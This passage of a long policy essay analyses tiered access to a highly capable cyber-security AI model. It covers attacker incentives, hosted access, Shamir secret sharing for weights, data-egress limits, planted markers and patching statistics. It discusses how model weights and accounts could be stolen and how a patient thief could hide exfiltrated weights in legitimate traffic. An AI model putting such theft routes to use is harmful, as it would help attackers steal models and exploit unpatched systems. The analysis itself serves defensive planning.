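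The February accusations also help test the concentration claim. The campaigns came before Anthropic announced Mythos, when customers in supported countries could buy its best models without special approval. Rivals evidently considered Claude worth copying even though tiered access had not made it scarcer. Anthropic's ban on sales to China did force them to use false accounts, but the ban was based on who the customers were rather than how dangerous the model was.

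### Whether restriction is the reason

AI developers would attract spies even if they sold every model to everyone. Their know-how could help a foreign company compete or a foreign army plan operations. The 2023 break-in at OpenAI and Ding's arrest both came at least two years before Project Glasswing. Of the incidents in 2026, the April breach is the clearest case of people seeking out a restricted model, and they appear to have been hobbyists.

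This suggests that restriction may add less risk for a developer than for one of its customers. In the contest model, suppose a developer is already worth 1,000 to a spy service for other reasons and spends 250 on defence. The chance of a successful theft is then 50%. If restriction adds 64 to the prize, the chance rises only to about 52%. The same addition raised the chance from 17% to 50% for the holder in the earlier example, which spent 25 on defence.

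These estimates are based on the assumption that exclusivity adds as much to a thief's prize at a developer as at a customer. That probably understates the critics' case against restriction, because a developer's weights should be worth more to a thief than a customer's account. If exclusivity doubled the developer's prize to 2,000, the chance of theft would rise to about 65%. The effect on developers could therefore be small or large, depending on how much attackers value exclusivity, which only they know.

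Comparing attack rates before and after a developer restricts a model would help show whether restriction attracts attackers, but it could overstate the effect. Suppose Anthropic faced 20 serious attempts in the three months before it announced Mythos and 50 in the three months after. Some of that increase would have happened anyway, because AI made attacks easier for everyone. If attempts on a similar developer without a restricted model rose from 20 to 40 over the same period, restriction could account for about ten of Anthropic's 30 additional attempts.

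Even those ten might be due to the model's greater value rather than its limited access. Anthropic restricted Mythos because it was unusually capable, so both changes came on the same day. To separate their effects, researchers would need a case in which access changed but the model stayed the same.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol comes close to providing a test of whether exclusivity attracts attackers, since it went from about 20 approved customers in June to being an ordinary model by November. If exclusivity does attract them, attempts to hijack the original customers' accounts should have fallen after OpenAI made Sol widely available. Attempts might also have fallen because newer models had overtaken Sol, so the weeks just before and after the wide release would be the most informative.

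Researchers could also use Anthropic's June expansion to test whether attacks rose more among organisations that received Mythos than among similar ones that were still waiting. They would have to allow for better detection, since Anthropic required the new holders to meet its security standards and a company with better monitoring will notice more attacks. Attackers would also have to know who had access, and this was easiest to find out for the eleven partners that Anthropic named in April.

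Counting attacks could still miss the most important change, because a government that makes a developer its top priority may replace ten simple attempts with one careful, more dangerous operation. What intruders look for once inside would be better evidence. The code in the Bybit theft activated for one particular wallet, which revealed what the thieves wanted. Similarly, if an intruder ignored payroll data and searched for the logins of approved Mythos users, that would be good evidence that restriction had attracted the attack.

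The developers and their customers have the logs needed for most of these tests, but the public accounts of the 2026 incidents don't include attack rates. OpenAI told Reuters how heavily attackers target it but gave no count or comparison with earlier years. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts and leaders in industry and government what the field needs most. Trusted systems for sharing incident reports and threat intelligence came second, after a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI. Some of the report's contributors work for companies that sell AI security, but they would gain less directly from shared incident reports than from the security testing and audits it also recommends.

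## How to restrict access without leaving a single prize

A developer that limits who can use a model still has to decide what each holder receives, for how long and on which machines. These decisions affect the number of people who could misuse the model, the value of what an attacker could steal, the strength of the defence and the chance of a leak. Each decision also has drawbacks, often for defenders.

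### Hosted access

Hosted access mainly reduces what a thief can gain by attacking each customer. Suppose using a model is worth 1 a day to a thief, and others will match the model in 200 days. Stolen weights are then worth 200, while an account the developer closes after 14 days is worth 14. In the contest model, a thief facing a defence of 10 has a 78% chance of getting the weights but only a 15% chance of getting the account.

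The value of a stolen account depends more on how soon the developer notices the theft than on how fast it responds. In the April breach of Mythos Preview, Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the outsiders had already had access for about two weeks. Responding instantly would have shortened that access by less than 1%, while noticing after one day would have shortened it by more than 90%.

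Hosted access also makes theft of the weights less likely, because customers don't have copies. The weights may still be in more than one place, since customers can reach Mythos through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as Anthropic. If each of these four companies stored a copy, with an independent 1% chance of it being stolen in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be about 4%. If 200 customers each had a copy with the same risk, the chance would be about 87%.

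The drawback of hosted access is that customers depend on the host. When Anthropic took Mythos 5 offline in June, its holders lost the model however well they had secured their accounts. Some outside evaluators also need to examine a model's internals, which ordinary hosted access doesn't allow. Hurel and colleagues therefore rate the risks separately for six kinds of access, and base their recommended controls on giving people only the access they need, for a limited time.

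### Results instead of the model

A developer can further reduce the number of people who could misuse a model by letting a security firm run it and give clients the findings. Under Anthropic's rules for such services, only the firm's staff may prompt the model, and they must review the work before the client gets it. Anthropic also approves some products that run Mythos in the background. For example, a patching tool could suggest patches without letting users request an exploit.

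Suppose 1,000 companies want to test their software. If each has its own access and a 1% chance of leaking it in a year, at least one leak that year is practically certain. If sixteen firms do the work instead, as in OpenAI's partner programme, and each has the same 1% chance, the chance of at least one leak is about 15%.

However, each of those firms would hold findings about roughly 60 clients. A list of unfixed flaws at 60 banks and hospitals would help even an attacker with no AI model, so this arrangement creates fewer, more valuable targets. A firm can limit the danger by deleting its findings after delivery, but it may need them later to check that the client's fixes work.

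The protection also varies between contracts. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's partners and their customers set the boundaries of each job, and that no fixed set of safeguards applies everywhere.

Findings can be dangerous in themselves. Claude Security is meant for code the customer owns, but anyone can copy an open-source program. If the tool can't verify who is responsible for the code, an attacker could upload a popular program and receive a list of its flaws without prompting Mythos.

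### Letting defenders go first

Timed exclusivity means giving the model to defenders, waiting while they fix flaws, and then widening access. Security researchers do something similar with individual flaws. By convention, they publish the details 90 days after discovery, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner, so that users have time to update.

The waiting helps only if people fix the flaws. In the earlier example, exclusivity made up 64 of a prize of 100, and a thief succeeded half the time against a defence of 25. Suppose all the exclusivity comes from flaws that only the restricted model can find. If users install fixes for 12% of these flaws, the prize falls to about 92 and the chance of theft to 48%. If they install fixes for 80%, the prize falls to about 49 and the chance of theft to 28%.

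### Flaws found and flaws fixed

The best public counts of fixes cover Anthropic's scans of open-source software. They come from Anthropic's first progress report on Glasswing, a dashboard that Anthropic (2026) updated in November, and *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank.

| Date and severity | Reported to maintainers | Fixed | Share fixed |
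|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May, serious flaws only (Anthropic) | 530 | 75 | 14% |
| Mid-June, all flaws (Atlantic Council) | 1,596 | 97 | 6% |
| 2 November, all flaws (Anthropic) | 5,087 | 629 | 12% |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had fixed doubled between June and November, but the number still unfixed tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500. Anthropic has a further backlog. Its models had found 37,966 candidate flaws by November, of which outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009. Only 1,862 of the confirmed flaws had gone to maintainers, a delay Anthropic blames on limited capacity. Some of the other 4,100 or so were already known or not worth fixing. The rest are a hoard much like the one Peter Williams stole from, although Anthropic intends to give them to maintainers. For now it publishes only a hash of each flaw it plans to report, a kind of fingerprint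 that will let it prove what it knew without revealing the details.

Companies seem to fix flaws in their own code faster than open-source maintainers do, which Anthropic attributes to open-source projects usually depending on volunteers for fixes. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of Claude Security patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a weaker public model. ETV Bharat reports a larger total of at least 129,000 verified flaws, found by Glasswing partners between April and July, but there is no matching count of fixes because fewer than half of the organisations surveyed said how many they had patched.

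Critics think the results are poor. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, reports only 217 fixes, 15 more than in September. VulnCheck counted entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic's own figure of 629 counts fixes that maintainers have released. The ledger is probably out of date, since VulnCheck itself traced 442 publicly catalogued flaws to Anthropic.

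Attackers are known to have exploited only two of those 442 flaws, and VulnCheck takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The same result could mean that defenders fixed the flaws in time. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to compare the 442 flaws with equally serious ones that other researchers disclosed in the same months.

VulnCheck also found that the ledger's duplicates had risen from two to 1,670 since September. The company suggests that other people are finding the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. This would fit the suspicion that AI has made rediscovery more common, but such a sudden jump could also come from a change in how Anthropic keeps its records.

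Outsiders still can't check most of this. Schneier complained in June, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, that Anthropic was asking people to trust its figures without seeing the details. The company now publishes details of open-source flaws once the disclosure period ends, but not of the partners' 129,000 flaws.

A released patch also has to reach users. An executive at the software company Red Hat estimates that Fortune 500 companies take over 40 days on average to install a patch for a critical flaw, according to TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk*. Anthropic says maintainers take two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, an average that presumably excludes the many they haven't got to. At these averages, even a flaw that maintainers handle promptly stays open at a large company for nearly eight weeks after it is reported.

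Those weeks are dangerous because Mythos Preview could turn recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits within hours, for about $2,000 each. A developer that widened access the day the patches came out would give attackers the model when it was most useful to them. The developer would do better to wait until most users have updated, unless an open-weight model catches up first. After that, the restriction would mostly hold back defenders.

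### Splitting the key to stored weights

A developer can encrypt its stored copies of a model's weights, but then it has to protect the key. If one person keeps the key, a thief needs to rob only that person. Giving copies to five people makes the developer less likely to lose the key, but it also gives a thief five people to choose from.

Adi Shamir solved this problem in *How to Share a Secret* (1979). His method splits a key among *n* parties so that any *k* of them can rebuild it, while fewer than *k* learn nothing about it. When *k* is 2, the key is the number at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis, and each party gets one point on the line. Any two points determine the line, but a single point doesn't reveal the key because a line through it could cross the axis anywhere.

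For any three out of five, the method uses a curve of the form

*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*²,

where *s* is the secret and the other two numbers are random. If *s* is 7 and the curve is 7 + 2*x* + *x*², the five shares are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42, the values of the curve at 1 to 5. The first three parties can recover the secret by calculating 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7. Any other three can do the same with different multipliers. Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime number, so that the size of a share gives no hint about the secret.

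The table compares four arrangements, assuming each party independently has a 10% chance of letting a thief copy its key or share, and separately a 10% chance of losing it.

| Arrangement | A thief gets the key | The company loses the key |
|---|---|---|
| One keeper | 10% | 10% |
| Five full copies | 41% | 0.001% |
| Any three of five shares | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All five shares needed | 0.001% | 41% |

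Requiring three of five shares is much better than relying on a single keeper on both counts. The thief gets enough shares if three, four or all five parties fail, with probabilities of 0.81%, 0.045% and 0.001%, or about 0.9% in total. But this calculation assumes that the parties fail independently. If all five stored their shares with the same password service, and that service had a 5% chance of a breach, the thief's chance would rise to about 6%. Another drawback is that three people must be available whenever the company needs to restore a backup.

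Secret sharing protects weights in storage much better than weights in use. To answer a customer, a server needs the decrypted weights in its memory, so someone must already have combined enough shares to decrypt them. An intruder who controls that server can read the weights without stealing any shares. In principle, several computers can run a model together without any of them having access to all of it, but with a large model this is far too slow for a commercial service.

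Secret sharing stops helping once a model is running, but the developer can still limit how much data leaves the servers. A large model's weights might take up a terabyte, while its answers are short texts. If the servers can send out no more than 10 gigabytes a day, copying the weights would take at least 100 days, which gives the company more time to notice. Anthropic announced such limits in May 2025. However, a busy service has to send out a lot of legitimate data, and a patient thief could hide the stolen weights in that traffic.

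### Tying access to people and devices

An API key is a string of characters, so anyone who copies it can normally use it from anywhere. Developers can lower the chance of a leak by making a stolen login useless on other machines. A physical security key, for example, keeps its secret on the device and responds only to the genuine website, so an employee who falls for a fake login page gives the thief nothing that works on the real one.

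At its two higher levels, Anthropic makes customers turn API keys off and use devices that the organisation controls. Instead of using a key, a customer's software can prove its identity through the customer's own cloud system and receive a temporary credential. A stolen key that the customer replaces every seven days will work for another three and a half days on average, compared with about 30 minutes for a credential that lasts an hour. Even 30 minutes may be enough for a reseller with many customers, so the developer also needs to cap the number of requests.

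Outsiders in the April breach could have done little with a key that worked only on a vendor's registered machines. The contractors could still have used it, and Williams had authorised access to everything he stole. Named accounts, unlike a shared key, at least show who made each request. These controls mainly burden freelancers and small firms, who may work on their own laptops and have nobody to manage these systems.

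### Planted markers

A planted marker is a unique secret with no legitimate use, such as a fake password. Anyone who tries it has seen something they shouldn't have.

The industrial security company Dragos tested AI hosting companies this way in 2026, as described in Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*. Between July and November, its researchers put unique web links and credentials into about two million prompts. Each secret appeared in only one prompt, so any use of it proved that someone had read that prompt. The earliest breach began in mid-July. People used the planted cloud credentials for tens of thousands of requests. Some of the prompts they had read included an instruction to the host not to keep them. OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many hosts, dropped three hosts but did not name them.

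A large number of markers can catch even a cautious thief. One who tries only one in every thousand secrets will still set off at least one of 5,000 markers 99% of the time. But a spy who reads every secret without trying any will set off none, so the absence of alarms doesn't show that a host is honest.

A developer can trace a leaked document by giving each holder a slightly different version. Eight sentences with two equally good wordings each make 256 versions, enough for the 200 organisations that had Mythos in June. If a copy appears online, the developer can tell from its wording which holder it came from, but not whether an employee leaked it or a thief took it. Luigi Auriemma's data acted as an accidental marker in Microsoft's 2012 leak, but every partner could have received the same data, so it linked the leak to the programme and not to a particular company.

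Markers lower the chance of a leak only if holders know about them and fear getting caught. Otherwise they only help the developer notice a leak sooner. Two holders can find the markers by comparing their copies, and a thief can rewrite the text to remove them. Security software that automatically opens every link can also set off false alarms.

### Defenders who are left out

All these measures still leave some honest people without the model. The R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, argues that tiered access hurts smaller defenders and rewards companies that can afford lawyers and lobbyists. It points out that Glasswing favoured large, well-known companies and OpenAI chose many of the same ones for the first release of GPT-5.5-Cyber.

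The institute would let the market decide who gets the best tools. In its example, a bank and an attacker have the same model, and the bank has the advantage because it can scan its own source code and fix a flaw permanently. The argument works well for organisations that write their own software, but it is weaker for a small hospital that buys its software, can't see the source code and has to wait for the supplier's patch. It also depends on defenders being able to fix flaws about as fast as attackers can find them. In open-source software, where both sides can read the code, maintainers had fixed only 12% of the reported flaws by November.

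R Street also argues that attackers already have good enough models. It cites a test by the security startup Aisle in which all eight models detected a well-known flaw that Mythos had found in the FreeBSD operating system. However, Aisle gave the models the relevant code, and much of the difficulty lies in knowing where to look in a whole operating system. Exploiting a flaw can also be harder than detecting it. In July, for example, Kimi K3 failed to write the most serious kind of Chrome exploit.

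Anthropic answers the charge of favouritism partly by saying that independent researchers can apply for its lowest level of access and that smaller organisations can use products that include Mythos. Milan Patel of Sophos, one of OpenAI's partners, told Help Net Security that the partner scheme brings "frontier-grade defense at scale" to organisations that couldn't deploy the models themselves. Sophos sells this service, but he is right that a hospital with no security staff would gain little from direct access to a model.

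His answer doesn't help a small security firm that competes with Sophos. The firm needs both Red Team Access and approval for client work, and Anthropic says high demand is making Red Team reviews take longer than its two-week target. While the firm waits, approved rivals have more time to win its customers.

### Clients' secrets in the logs

Monitoring creates another prize. A bank's requests to Mythos may contain its source code and flaws it hasn't fixed, and Anthropic normally requires customers to let it keep such data. Logs from 200 organisations would be worth more to a spy than those from any one of them. Computer scientists saw the same problem in key escrow. The Dragos experiment shows that a promise not to keep data is hard for a customer to verify, though it concerned other hosting companies and is no evidence that Anthropic's logs have leaked.

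Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. This would spread the prize among many customers, but it could also give a dishonest holder more chances to tamper with the evidence. Deleting logs sooner is a simpler way to reduce the prize, but it limits later investigations. Thirty days of logs would have covered the whole April breach but only a small part of the three years in which Williams was stealing from Trenchant.

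### Money for repairs

The Stimson Center thinks restriction diverts money from patching and mentions a proposal to cut CISA's budget by $700 million for 2027, but it gives no evidence that restricting Mythos caused the proposal. Anthropic's own spending is more relevant. At the launch of Glasswing, Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits for using its model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. In August it added $35 million for securing open-source software, including patching, but this was again in credits, which can help a maintainer write a patch but can't be used to pay a colleague to review it.

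Other companies have promised far more. Within a week of Anthropic's first progress report, IBM and Red Hat announced a $5 billion project with 20,000 engineers to find flaws and distribute tested patches. Poireault (2026) describes other joint efforts across the industry in *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*. These are pledges, and some come from companies that sell security products, but they suggest that Mythos drew attention to repairs. An open release might have done so too, but attackers would have been using the model at the same time. Stimson accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, so its disagreement with Anthropic is largely about how long such restrictions should last.

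More money for finding flaws can slow repairs. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they need time to write patches. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), Anthropic launched a tool in October that lets maintainers request a scan and check the results themselves. The tool makes up for the shortage of reviewers at Anthropic by giving the work to volunteers. By early November, the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic and confirmed six, all of low severity. Checking the 19 rejected reports took time they could have spent on fixes.
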